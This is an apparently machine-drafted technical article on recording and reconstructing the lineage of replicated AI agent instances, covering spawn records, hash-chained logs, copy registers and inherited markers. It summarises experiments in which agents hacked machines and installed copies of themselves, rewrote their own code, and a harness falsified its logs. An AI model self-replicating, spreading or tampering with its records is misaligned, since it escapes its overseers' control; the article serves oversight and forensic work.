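# Tracking and reconstructing the lineage of replicated AI instances

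## What counts as a copy, and why its parent matters

Tracking the lineage of AI instances means working out which running copy of a system started which others. This is needed because AI agents, programs in which a language model pursues a task by issuing a series of commands to a computer, can start other agents. Coding agents routinely do this to hand part of a job to a helper. In security experiments published in 2026, agents also installed copies of themselves on other machines, and some of those copies did the same. A researcher may want to know whether copies inherit behaviors from the copy that made them. An investigator who has found one copy on a server needs to know who or what installed it and where the others are.

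### Instances and families

An *instance* is one running AI system. It consists of a model, a prompt containing its instructions, a *harness*, and often a memory where it keeps notes. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools and runs it in a loop so it can act. The model is a large file of numbers, called *weights*. Training sets these weights, which determine how the model responds. Many instances can run from the same weights at once.

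An instance that starts another is the *parent*, and the instance it starts is the *child*. Suppose an engineer starts instance A. A starts B and C, then B starts D and E, and C starts F. A is the *founder*, the instance from which all the others descend. An instance's *generation* is the number of parent-to-child steps between it and the founder, so A is in generation 0, B and C are in generation 1, and D, E and F are in generation 2. A *branch* is one instance with all its descendants, so B, D and E form one branch and C and F form another. A *lineage tree* is a diagram with an arrow from every parent to each of its children. If C and E had started F jointly and pooled their notes to make its memory, F would have two parents and the diagram would be a network.

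An instance's parent here is the instance that started it, however different the two are. A child may even run on a different model from its parent. An instance is also distinct from the machine it runs on. If someone wipes a server and another copy later takes it over, that server has held two instances, possibly from different branches.

### What passes from parent to child

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model can reproduce by what the child inherits, where variation comes from and what resources a copy requires. The table below adds two ways that require few resources, a repeat download and a new session.

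| Way of copying | What the child gets from its parent | What can differ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The weights, exactly, and usually the harness and prompt | Nothing in the weights | A file transfer |
| Download the same public weights again | The choice of model, and any harness or prompt the parent adds | Nothing in the weights, but they come from a third party | A download |
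| Start a new session with an inherited prompt or memory | Text: instructions, notes, settings | Whatever the parent edits or leaves out; possibly the model too | A few small files |
| Fine-tune a copy (train it further on chosen examples) | The weights as a starting point, and the training examples | The weights shift; the examples may change | One fine-tuning run |
| Train a new model from an inherited program | The program and the data in it, but not the weights | Copying errors in the program; new weights every time | A full training run |

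The difference between the top two rows is easy to miss because the child ends up with the same file either way. It arose unprompted in experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked agents to set up a working copy of a model on another machine. Most of the successful agents sent the weights directly, but some noticed that the same weights were on Hugging Face, a public model repository, and downloaded them from there. In those cases, an investigator looking for a transfer of the weights from the parent's machine to the child's will not find one.

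Copying text is even easier. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source framework that calls a language model to do the reasoning. Such an agent can reproduce by copying the files, though it then relies more heavily on outside resources. A parent can pass on its memory the same way. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built at the University of Toronto in which each new copy received its parent's knowledge of which targets remained. But the copies also posted what they found to a common store that all copies could read, so a fact in one instance's memory may not have come from its parent. Copies on weak machines relied on copies elsewhere to do their reasoning, using machines with a GPU, the kind of processor that large models need.

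Fine-tuning can transfer a trait to another model without the parent's weights. In the LessWrong post *persona self replication experiment*, a persona that had emerged in OpenAI's GPT-4o was given access to fine-tuning services and help from a stronger model, Sonnet 4.5. It directed its own transfer onto an ordinary GPT-4o and, with slightly less fidelity, onto Llama-70B, which has a different architecture. Comparing that Llama model's weights with GPT-4o's would reveal no kinship.

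Training a new model from an inherited program is the most indirect route. In Hintze's version, the parent model emits a short program that builds and trains a new model, which learns to emit the program itself. The parent produces its output by random sampling, so it makes occasional mistakes, and a child that still works inherits them. Hintze also tried teaching, in which the child learns from text that its parent generates. The child acquired the program almost exactly but only part of the parent's knowledge, and the process took billions of tokens (word fragments) and days of GPU time. Hintze also discusses fine-tuning a copied model on an inherited set of examples, but did not test it.

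### Why exact copies hide their parentage

A child whose weights, prompt and memory are identical to its parent's at the start is an *exact copy*. Exact copies pose the basic difficulty in reconstructing lineage. If A to F are all exact copies and an investigator has each instance's files as they were when it started, D is as close to F as it is to B, and the same holds for every other comparison. Even if the investigator knows that A is the founder, the files fit every possible family tree equally well. Cayley's formula gives *n*^(*n*−2) trees for *n* labelled members with a known founder, which for six instances is 6⁴, or 1,296. Knowing the order in which the instances started would help, since a parent must exist before its child. The second instance would then have one possible parent, the third two, and so on up to five for the sixth, which still leaves 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 trees.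 A better algorithm can't reduce this number, because the files hold no information about which instance was copied from which.

In one run by Air and colleagues, an agent copied itself to a second machine, that copy made another on a third, and the copy there made one on a fourth. Each had the same weights, harness and prompt, so those components can't be used to tell the child from the great-grandchild. The researchers knew the order because they had set up the machines and the route between them.

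Running instances drift apart as they get different tasks, make different random choices and write different notes. Most of these differences identify an instance without revealing its parent. The useful ones are changes that an instance acquires before it has children and then passes on. If B writes an odd phrase into its memory and afterwards starts D and E, all three will carry the phrase while A, C and F will not. This groups B, D and E together, but doesn't by itself show which of them came first. Copying errors work the same way. In one of Hintze's families, a garbled word in a comment, which had no effect on the program, passed to all twenty children of the instance that first had it. Hintze argues that a model which replicates by copying its weight file cannot evolve, because the copies don't vary. The lack of variation also removes the evidence of descent.

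If the copies are exact, somebody has to add information showing which came from which. One way is a *spawn record*, a log entry written when a child starts that names the parent and lists what the parent passed on. Another is an *inherited marker*, a piece of data that each child receives and extends, and that has no effect on behaviour.

### How far chains of copies have gone

Until 2026, most evidence for self-replication covered only parts of the process. RepliBench, a benchmark from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), split the ability into component skills. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at least once in ten tries more than half the time on 15 of the benchmark's 20 task families, but nobody ran the skills together from start to finish. Other researchers had shown an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) copying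 itself to a machine it could already access. None of this work produced copies of copies that had spread by breaking into machines.

In each of 15 runs in Toronto, Guan and colleagues released a single agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it to run for seven days without human help. On average, the agents gained full control of 23.1 machines and set up working copies on 20.4, about 62% of the network. The families reached a mean of 5.1 generations and a maximum of 7. The agents ran on an unmodified open-weight model that fits on a single GPU, so no company could have cut off their access. The researchers drew a propagation tree for every run, counting the first agent as generation 0. These are effectively lineage trees, although their points represent machines.

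The conditions favoured the worm. Each machine had at least one planted weakness, and the network had no active defence software. Guan and colleagues call this density of weaknesses artificial and do not claim that their agents could find rare weak machines in a well-kept network, or do so undetected. Individual attacks were unreliable, and the worm spread a good deal further because many copies repeatedly tried the same difficult machines. A better-kept network would probably produce smaller families and shorter lines of descent, though nobody has measured by how much.

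Palisade's best-known result measures something narrower. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts (6%), and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). Air and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered requests, whether or not it could make further copies, and they excluded runs in which the model refused. Excluding refusals makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused in 4 of 40 runs, but a large one for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 and succeeded in 12 of the remaining 36 (33%). The Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they installed a different model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. An Opus instance that starts a Qwen instance is its parent under the definition above, but calling this "self-replication" uses the term loosely.

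Only the open-weight models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest success rate among them, at 33% (16 of 48 attempts). The same model made the chain of four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes from a single prompt and without human intervention. That was one demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate. The researchers tested the later links separately with a larger Qwen model, which succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first link, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

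Each target had one easy weakness and no defences, and the agents knew which machine to attack, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* also stresses. Palisade's public simulator, in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, assumes an endless supply of such targets, and the group presents the figure as an upper limit. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. O'Reilly added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very hard to miss. This is a good objection to direct copying of weights, but a weaker one for agents that consist of a few text files. Downloading the weights again for each copy also moves the traffic to a connection with a public site.

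Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on October 12, 2026, concerns cheap household devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread installations of a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to all eight machines of a small test network in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters (individual weights), ran on a separate server throughout. Models small enough for the devices could manage separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, as The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* also reports. The installations are children of a GLM-5.2 instance in the sense that it started them, but nothing in the trials suggests that they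 could have had children without it.

The researchers had left the machines open on purpose, and William Zhou and Daniel Freeman describe the result in their report as an upper bound on real-world success. They roughly estimate that a small model will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if past trends hold. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the reply from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, that the experiments contained no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. Kurtzer has a point about replication in the strict sense, since the model that did the copying was never the one copied. The Toronto runs are much stronger evidence of long, branching families.

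In the Toronto and Palisade experiments, the researchers also told the agents to spread. They measured the agents' ability to do so, not how often an agent would spread without being told to.

### Two uses for a lineage tree

A laboratory may want a lineage tree to measure inheritance. For example, a researcher can use the tree to test whether cautious parents have cautious children, and whether cautious instances leave more descendants. Everyone involved cooperates, and the laboratory controls the harness, can log every start, and can repeat the run if the log is faulty. It needs the right parent for most instances, including those that failed early and left no children, because a tree of survivors alone would distort any measure of selection. A few random errors do limited harm. If one recorded parent in five is wrong, and the wrong parents' traits are uncorrelated with the children's,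 a true parent–child correlation of 0.60 will appear as about 0.48.

An investigator who traces unauthorised copies is in a much worse position. The instances may sit on machines that belong to strangers, some of whom have already wiped them. The person behind the copies may have deleted logs or planted false ones. The agents themselves may also interfere. Guan and colleagues saw theirs rewrite their own code several times after failed attempts, and concluded that any safeguard must sit where the agent cannot reach it. A lineage log on the agent's own machine is exposed to the same tampering. Errors also do more harm here. One wrong link near the founder can implicate the wrong person, and one missed instance can undo a clean-up, because the surviving copies of the Toronto worm could retake machines that a defender had restored. However, the investigator often doesn't need the full tree,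 since a reliable path from one seized copy back to its founder may settle who is responsible.

The laboratory can therefore rely mainly on *recording* descent by writing down each parent and child at the moment of copying. The investigator often has to *reconstruct* it afterwards from what the instances still carry, such as their weights, prompts, memory and answers to questions. A sound record identifies the parent directly, while reconstruction usually supports only a weaker conclusion, such as that D and E probably belong to one branch because they share something F lacks. Reconstruction gives no result when the copies are exact and unmarked.

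## Logging each copy as it is made

To record lineage as copies are made, a laboratory needs a spawn record with about ten fields for each copy. How far a reader can trust the record depends mostly on which program writes it. Even a flawless log omits copies made outside the logging system, so the laboratory also needs a way to estimate how many it has missed.

### What a spawn record contains

Several of the fields are *hashes*, short strings that a program computes from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

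Each copy must get a new child identifier. A hash of the child's files won't work because exact copies have the same hash. Restoring an old version of an agent causes the same problem. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) solve it by giving each new version a serial number that the system never reuses. The parent identifier links each child to its parent in the tree, and a child with several parents needs a list of parent identifiers.

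A copy's start time rules out any possible parent that started later. Clocks on different machines disagree, so numbering the copies in a single log is a more reliable way to record their order. The host field identifies the machine the copy runs on, so someone can find the copy and check the record against the machine's own logs.

Weights, prompt and memory need separate hashes, because with a single hash of all three, a researcher could tell that a child differs from its parent but not which part differs. If the model runs on a company's servers, the harness can't read the weights, so it records the model name and version that the company gives instead. The record also needs the harness version and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. Without them, a researcher could mistake the effect of a software update or a different sampling setting for a change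 in what the child inherited.

Another field records the person or organisation whose request led to the copy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an investigation of illegal network access in which the trail ends at an agent that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". Nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents involved no longer exist. An instance's own name for itself is therefore not enough. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a stronger option, a signed chain that ties each action to a human authorisation and its limits. For a great-grandchild, this chain would run back through every parent to the request that started the founder.

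The last field is a signature, which lets a reader check whose key signed the record. Here are invented records for three members of the family in the previous section, in which A started B and B started D. Each hash is shortened to its first four characters.

| Field | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child identifier | i-0001 | i-0002 | i-0004 |
| Parent identifier | none | i-0001 | i-0002 |
| Start time (UTC) | 1 Dec, 09:00:00 | 1 Dec, 09:14:22 | 1 Dec, 10:41:07 |
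| Host | lab-03 | lab-03 | lab-07 |
| Weights hash | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Prompt hash | a904 | a904 | a904 |
| Memory hash | e3b0 (empty file) | e3b0 (empty file) | 51fd |
| Harness version | 2.3.1 | 2.3.1 | 2.4.0 |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0.7, seed 11 | temperature 0.7, seed 12 | temperature 0.7, seed 13 |
| Who asked | engineer 17 | engineer 17, through i-0001 | engineer 17, through i-0001 and i-0002 |
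| Signature | launcher's key | launcher's key | launcher's key |

B is an exact copy of A, as the matching hashes show. D started with notes that B had written, and it ran on a newer harness. If D turns out to be more cautious than B, a researcher can first test whether the notes or the harness explains the difference.

### Who writes the record

Four programs could write the record: the parent, the child, the launcher (the service that starts programs on request, such as a laboratory's job scheduler) or the host machine's operating system. Each has direct access to different facts and can make different errors.

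| Writer | Direct access to | Can leave out | Can falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | What it chose to pass on, and its stated reason | Any child it prefers to hide | Everything, including hashes of files it never sent |
| Child | The files it received | Its own birth, if it crashes before writing | Its parent's identity, which it has only from the files it received |
| Launcher | The request, the files and the start time | Copies that start without it, for example on a stolen machine | The parent's name, if the request came with stolen credentials |
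| Host machine | Running programs and network connections | Copies on other machines | Anything, once an intruder has administrator rights |

Agent software today mostly leaves this logging to the harness, so in effect the system that makes the copies also keeps the record of them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. They also made one harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness protected its records with a hash chain, a method described below, and the chain passed its check in all 28 cases.

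Records also go wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one command per turn. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and kept no record of either the reply or the rejection. This or a similar rejection affected 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A rejected command starts no child, but a researcher counting instances' attempts to copy themselves would undercount them.

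Careful reading misses many such faults. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records, and the best AI reader noticed about half of them. Comparing the records with a separate ledger worked far better. The test environment logged the traffic between harness and model, and checking the records and this ledger against each other in both directions exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were coding tasks on machines the researchers controlled. The ledger would not have included a child copy that ran on someone else's server and used a different model.

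*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) also describes a design in which outside services write the authoritative fields, though the agent can interpret its own identity and history. This suggests that, for spawn records, the launcher should write the main entry, the host machine should write a second one, and the child should report hashes of what it received. If these disagree, the laboratory can't tell from that alone which is wrong, but it knows where to look.

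### Hash chains and signatures

A log of separate records is easy to edit afterwards. A *hash chain* makes edits visible by including in each record's hash the hash of the record before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, uses the following scheme. For record number *i* with contents *r*ᵢ, the program computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *r*ᵢ)

where H is the hash function SHA-256 and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Logging and checking then go as follows.

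1. The writer puts the fields in a fixed order and format, so that the same record always gives the same hash.
2. It combines them with the record's number and the previous hash, computes the new hash and stores it with the record.
3. It signs the newest hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
4. It sends the newest hash and the number of records to somebody outside its control.
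5. A checker recomputes every hash from the start and compares the last one with the copy held outside.

If someone edits record 2 so that B's parent is no longer A, the stored *h*₂ no longer matches the record. The forger can compute a new *h*₂, but *h*₃ depends on it, so the forger must also replace every later hash. An administrator with the signing key can do this and produce a consistent false log. The forgery is then detectable only by comparing the log's last hash with a copy of the original that someone else holds.

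The number of records matters because deleting the last two of six records, for example, leaves four that still form a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains for its own log. A dishonest log keeper can also show different versions of the log to different people. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), this risk is familiar from Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for the certificates that identify websites, and one defence is to have several independent witnesses sign each new total before anyone accepts it.

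If the parent keeps its private key among the files it passes on, the child and every later descendant can sign as the parent. A signature then identifies the lineage but not the instance that signed. The key should be kept by the launcher or in hardware that the agent can't read.

Signatures and hashes protect a record only after it is written, so a false record can still carry a valid signature. A mismatched hash proves that a record has changed, but a matching hash shows only that nothing has changed since the recording, as *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) notes about a laboratory notebook kept by software.

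An intact chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) constructs a case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, while the mail server shows four from the same account. The paper also gives a short proof that applies equally to copies. Two histories can have identical logs even if the agent recorded every copy in one and left out a copy in the other. Any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both, so it can't certify the first as complete without wrongly certifying the second. An independent record of every copy would help, such as one kept by a launcher with sole control over the machines.

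The law does not yet require much of this logging. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, with the first duties applying from December 2027. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article does not prescribe cryptographic protection. A draft internet standard for agent logs includes hash chains and makes signatures optional.

### Storing every parent link

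Researchers in *digital evolution*, who study small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer, have kept such family trees for decades. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson (2024) describe the usual method and the computing resources it needs in *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications*. At each birth, the tracker adds the child to the tree and links it to its parent. This takes the same small amount of time however large the tree is, and the resulting tree is exact.

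A full tree takes a lot of storage because it keeps a record of every program that ever lived. Common simulations produce around 200 million copies a day, which would take up 200 gigabytes at an assumed kilobyte per record. The standard solution is to delete branches that have died out. Each entry stores a count of its child branches that still have a living member. In the family of six, suppose A, B and C have stopped while D, E and F are running. When D stops, the tracker deletes it and lowers B's count from two to one. When E stops, B's count falls to zero, so the tracker deletes E and B, then lowers A's count. It keeps A because C's branch still contains F. With this pruning, the space a tree needs typically grows with the number of programs now alive. The tree also keeps one unbranched trunk leading back to the founder, which the tracker can discard too.

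Families of AI instances are tiny by this standard. At a kilobyte each, records of even the 13,000 copies in Palisade's simulator would fill only 13 megabytes. A laboratory therefore has little reason to prune its records, and a good reason to keep them all, because pruning removes the childless instances needed to measure selection.

The more serious problem for AI instances is that the work is spread over many machines. Either each machine reports every new copy to a central log, or each keeps its own log and someone joins them later. Messages can arrive in the wrong order, so the tracker may receive a copy's record before its parent's. This is easily fixed by holding the record back until the parent's arrives. Pruning is harder, because the tracker may delete a branch that seems extinct just before a record arrives showing that it had a child on another machine. To avoid this, the machines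 must synchronise before each deletion or send notices of extinction back along the path the lineage took between machines.

A lost message leaves a lasting gap in the lineage. If B's spawn record disappears, half the family (B, D and E) loses its connection to A. This gap is visible because the records for D and E list a parent that has no entry. If D's record disappears, nothing in the log shows that D existed. Moreno and colleagues see no clear way for exact tracking to recover from missing data. For computations spread over many machines, they prefer to store the evidence in the copies themselves, as inherited markers.

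### Two designs from 2026

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Code Is the Body*, describe a system that must record a child agent's ancestry before it can finish creating the child. They treat an agent as a software repository, which is a folder of code, prompts, skills and tests. Each saved version of the folder has its own identifier. Memory and passwords stay with the individual agent, and the language model is an outside service that the agent can replace. A program called Genesis creates a child in six steps.

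1. It checks that the ancestor's repository has no unsaved changes and records the full identifier of that version.
2. It copies the files the ancestor declares as its own, changing the name where necessary.
3. It writes the child's identity, mission and generation, along with the parent's version.
4. It sets up an independent repository.
5. It installs the required software and runs the tests that the child inherited, stopping if any fail.
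6. It saves the child's first version, the "birth commit", and then stores that version's identifier in a second entry.

The second entry is necessary because a version's identifier is a hash of its contents, so no version can contain its own identifier.

The result is a precise link between two versions of the code, but a less complete record of running instances. If somebody ran the same repository on two machines, the lineage would still contain one agent. A child that fails its tests gets no birth commit, so a laboratory studying selection would have to log the failures separately. The lineage records are also not protected against tampering. The evidence so far consists of software tests, which created children and grandchildren with full identifiers, and one line of four agents named Lucy, Adam, Seth and Enoch. That line is older than the current record format and includes no siblings.

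Zhu and Wang worry instead that copying an agent also copies its permissions. If an agent that may spend 100 units makes two copies, the copies could together spend 200. In their design, a ledger outside the agents gives every authorised instance, which they call a "generation", exactly one authorising parent. When an instance forks, the ledger divides its remaining budget among the children and cancels the parent's authority in the same step.

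Each instance's identifier is a hash of its serial number, parent, full line of ancestors and manifest. The manifest has eight fields, including hashes of the code, the skills, the memory policy and the choice of model. It leaves out the contents of the memory, so it could not replace the spawn record above.

Revocation relies on each instance carrying its own label and those of its ancestors. If the six instances are labelled *a*, *b*, *c* and so on, B carries the set {*a*, *b*}, D carries {*a*, *b*, *d*} and F carries {*a*, *c*, *f*}. To revoke B and all its descendants, the ledger adds *b* to a permanent list. A gatekeeper checks every protected action, such as a payment, and refuses any instance whose set includes a listed label. If D forks next week, its children will carry *b* too. Nobody has to find them or know that they are running, because the gatekeeper will refuse even a descendant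 that has been offline for months when it makes its next request. Restoring an old version doesn't avoid revocation either, since the restored version gets a new serial number and a new place in the tree.

The prototype gave the intended answer in all 32 test cases under two setups, and a separate checking program rejected all 28 doctored histories. This is evidence that the software follows its own rules. The security proofs assume that every protected action passes through the gatekeeper and that every instance has a registered parent, and the prototype does not yet verify signatures or authenticate whoever sends a command. The tree also can't represent many real families, because an agent can't give part of its authority to a helper and keep working under the rest, and no child can have two authorising parents.

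### Refusing service to unregistered copies

Both designs cover only copies made through them. One way to extend their reach is to make other copies harder to use. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving individual instances an identifier that anyone dealing with them could look up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to replication. Each new copy would get a child entry in a register under the agent that made it, with a named person or company legally responsible for both. Banks, airlines and other businesses would turn away any agent without a valid entry, and a registered parent's own control software would block requests for an unregistered child.

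How well this would work depends on what a copy needs from others. An agent that has to rent computing power or open an account would be blocked if most sellers took part. The Toronto worm needed neither, since it ran on an openly available model and took over the machines it used. Blycha and colleagues accept that registration can't keep such a model from spreading to hardware outside the system. They claim only that it reduces what the copies can obtain, and they have not yet tested by how much.

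Registering every instance raises privacy concerns. People use agents for medical questions, job searches and political work, and whoever controls the register could connect these activities to one person. Blycha and colleagues reply that the public register can omit names. A business would see that an agent has a responsible owner and what it is allowed to do, while the parties to the transaction would keep the detailed history. Sensitive log contents can also be temporary. *aiAuthZ* encrypts them and erases them after a set period, but keeps the hashes so the chain still passes its check.

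This answers only part of the objection, because someone still holds the list that connects entries to names, and businesses that receive the same identifier can pool what they have seen without knowing the name. Limiting registration to riskier uses would help more. *IDs for AI Systems* considers identifiers most justified where an agent makes financial transactions or contacts real people. Under that standard, many private conversations would not be registered.

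### Estimating how many copies are missing

A laboratory can estimate the gaps in its log by making a second, independent count. Ecologists do the same with animals, under the name *capture–recapture*. Suppose a log lists 120 running copies, a scan of the network finds 90, and 72 of these are in both. The log therefore contains 72 of the 90 copies that the scan found, or 80%. If it contains 80% of *all* copies, the total is 120 / 0.8 = 150. In general,

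*N* ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m* = (120 × 90) / 72 = 150

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two counts and *m* is the overlap. The log and the scan together identify 120 + 90 − 72 = 138 different copies, so about 12 have escaped both. The log alone has missed about 30. Chance adds a margin of roughly ten copies either way, using the standard formula for a 95% interval.

The calculation assumes *independence*, meaning that the scan is equally likely to find a copy whether or not the log lists it. This often fails because whatever hides a copy from the log tends to hide it from the scan too. Suppose there are 180 copies. Of these, 120 are on well-managed servers, where the log lists 100, the scan finds 84 and 70 are in both. The other 60 are on neglected machines, where the log lists 20, the scan finds 6 and 2 are in both. The totals are again 120, 90 and 72, so the estimate is again 150, which is 30 too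 low. Estimating the two groups separately correctly gives 120 and 60, but that requires knowing which copies belong to which group. The estimate excludes copies that neither method could ever find, such as those on a stranger's server.

The estimate will instead be too high if the log mainly covers the data centre and the scan mainly covers office computers, because the overlap will be small. Poor matching also raises the estimate. Exact copies look alike, so the scan must read each one's identifier to match it with a log entry. If it fails to match 8 of the 72, the estimate rises to about 169.

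The two counts must also refer to the same moment. If 30 of the 120 logged copies had already stopped when the scan ran, the correct first count is 90, and the estimate falls to 90 × 90 / 72, or about 113.

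## Giving every copy a marker that it inherits and extends

A central log has a gap wherever the program that writes it missed a copy. An inherited marker avoids this by keeping the evidence in the copies themselves. Each child gets its parent's marker with one random value added at the end, so anyone who finds two instances can compare their markers to estimate when their lines split. *Hereditary Stratigraphy* (Moreno, Dolson and Ofria, 2022) introduced the method for digital evolution and took the name from geology. If a half-formed rock were copied and the copy moved elsewhere, the two rocks would have the same layers up to the move and different layers above them.

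### Four instances by hand

The procedure has four steps.

1. The founder's marker is a single random value.
2. When an instance starts a child, the child copies the whole marker and appends a new random value.
3. An investigator collects the markers of every instance within reach and lines them up from the first value.
4. For each pair, the investigator looks for the first position at which the values differ. The two lines had split by that generation.

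In the family from the first section, A started B and C, B started D and E, and C started F. Suppose A and B have disappeared and the investigator finds the other four. Each value below is eight bits long and written as two characters.

| Instance | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3f | 71 | |
| D | 3f | a2 | 0c |
| E | 3f | a2 | d8 |
| F | 3f | 71 | 5e |

D and E match in generations 0 and 1 but differ in generation 2, so their last common ancestor was in generation 1. D and F already differ in generation 1, so their last common ancestor was in generation 0. C's marker matches F's but ends one value earlier, so C is F's parent.

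Comparing every pair is slow in a large family, but a *prefix tree* gives the whole lineage tree directly. For each marker, the program starts at the first value, follows existing branches while the values match, and adds a new branch for the rest. C goes in first, as 3f followed by 71. D matches 3f, but the tree has no a2 after it, so the program adds a branch with a2 and 0c. E follows 3f and a2 and branches off with d8. F follows 3f and 71, and its last value, 5e, goes below C.

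The finished tree has two points with no instance attached, 3f (A) and a2 (B). The investigator has none of B's files but can infer that it existed, belonged to generation 1 and started both D and E. Without markers, six exact copies with a known founder fit 1,296 different trees. Here the markers of four copies are enough to recover the true tree, unless two lines drew the same value by chance.

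A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match. Two instances with a common ancestor in generation 1 must both carry that ancestor's value, so a mismatch there proves that they had separate ancestors in that generation. A match may be a coincidence, because even if D and E had different parents, there would be a 1 in 256 chance that those parents drew the same value.

### How long the values are and which ones to keep

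Digital evolution experiments put a marker in every simulated organism and run for thousands or millions of generations. Memory is too limited to keep every value in a marker and make each one long, so researchers have to choose between many short values and a few long ones.

A value of *b* bits matches by chance with probability *p* = 1/2^*b*. After two lines split, the average number of false matches before the first mismatch is

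*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*) = 1 / (2^*b* − 1)

This is 1 for one-bit values and 1/255 for eight-bit values. With 64-bit values, a false match is unlikely enough to ignore. Suppose a marker holds 64 bits in total and must cover 1,024 generations with even spacing.

| | One-bit values | Eight-bit values |
|---|---|---|
| Values kept | 64 | 8 |
| Generations between them | 16 | 128 |
| Average false matches after a split | 1 | 0.004 |
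| Average error from false matches | 16 generations | half a generation |

Suppose the last common ancestor of two organisms lived in generation 500. With eight-bit values, their markers match at generation 384 and almost certainly differ at 512, so the ancestor lived somewhere between generations 384 and 511, a range of 128 generations. With one-bit values, the first mismatch is most likely also at 512. The researcher can't trust the match just before it, at 496, because it had an even chance of being a coincidence. But the probability of five coincidental matches in a row is 1/32, or about 3%. Counting back five values gives generation 432, so with about 97% confidence the ancestor lived between generations 432 and 511. This range of 80 generations is narrower than the eight-bit marker's, even after allowing for coincidental matches.

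The 2022 experiments are consistent with this arithmetic. Moreno and colleagues compared one-bit with 64-bit values under 30 conditions. The one-bit values gave better trees in 20, equally good ones in 7 and worse ones in 3. The one-bit markers also used slightly more of the available space, but the difference was usually under 10%, and the researchers doubt that it explains the result.

The program also has to delete old values during the run, usually without knowing how long the run will last. The simplest rule is to keep one value per fixed number of generations, but then the marker grows without limit. To keep even spacing within a fixed size, the program can delete every second value whenever it has twice as many as it needs, then continue at double the spacing. The gaps therefore widen as the family gets older.

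Another rule keeps more values from recent generations than from older ones. It limits the gap between kept values around any generation to a set fraction of the time since that generation. To date a common ancestor to within 10% of its age, a marker needs 41 values after a thousand generations, 85 after a million and 177 after a trillion. With one-byte values, the longest of these markers takes up less than a kilobyte. This rule gave better trees than even spacing in 28 of the 45 comparisons in the 2022 paper and worse ones in 3, probably because most of the splits among living organisms are recent.

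These early markers were lists that the program kept in order. In *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the list with a fixed block of memory, in which each new value overwrites a slot chosen by a formula. A reader can work out which generation a value came from using only its slot and the number of generations so far. One-bit values therefore don't need time stamps, which at 32 bits each would take up far more space than the values themselves. In the Python versions, updating a list took 7 to 34 times as long as updating a block. With either design, every member of the family must follow the same deletion rule, because otherwise two markers may hold values from different generations, leaving little to compare.

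### How close the trees come to the truth

Researchers can test the method only on runs where they know the true tree. In the 2022 experiments, they took trees from simulations of 100 to 165 organisms over 500 to 5,000 generations, passed markers down them and tried to recover the trees from the final generation. With 64-bit markers, they recovered between 47.75% and 85.70% of the information in the true tree, depending on the settings and on how selection worked in the simulation. Markers of 4,096 bits did about as well, at 51.13% to 83.53%. Part of the difficulty is that some parents have many children. To show this correctly, the reconstruction must place several splits at exactly the same moment, and small dating errors turn one large split into a series of small ones.

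*Triplet distance* is easier to interpret. It is the share of triples, or sets of three instances, for which the true and reconstructed trees differ on which two are most closely related. Among D, E and F, the true pair is D and E, so a tree that paired E with F would get this triple wrong. A tree that resolved every triple at random would get about two thirds of them wrong and score 0.67.

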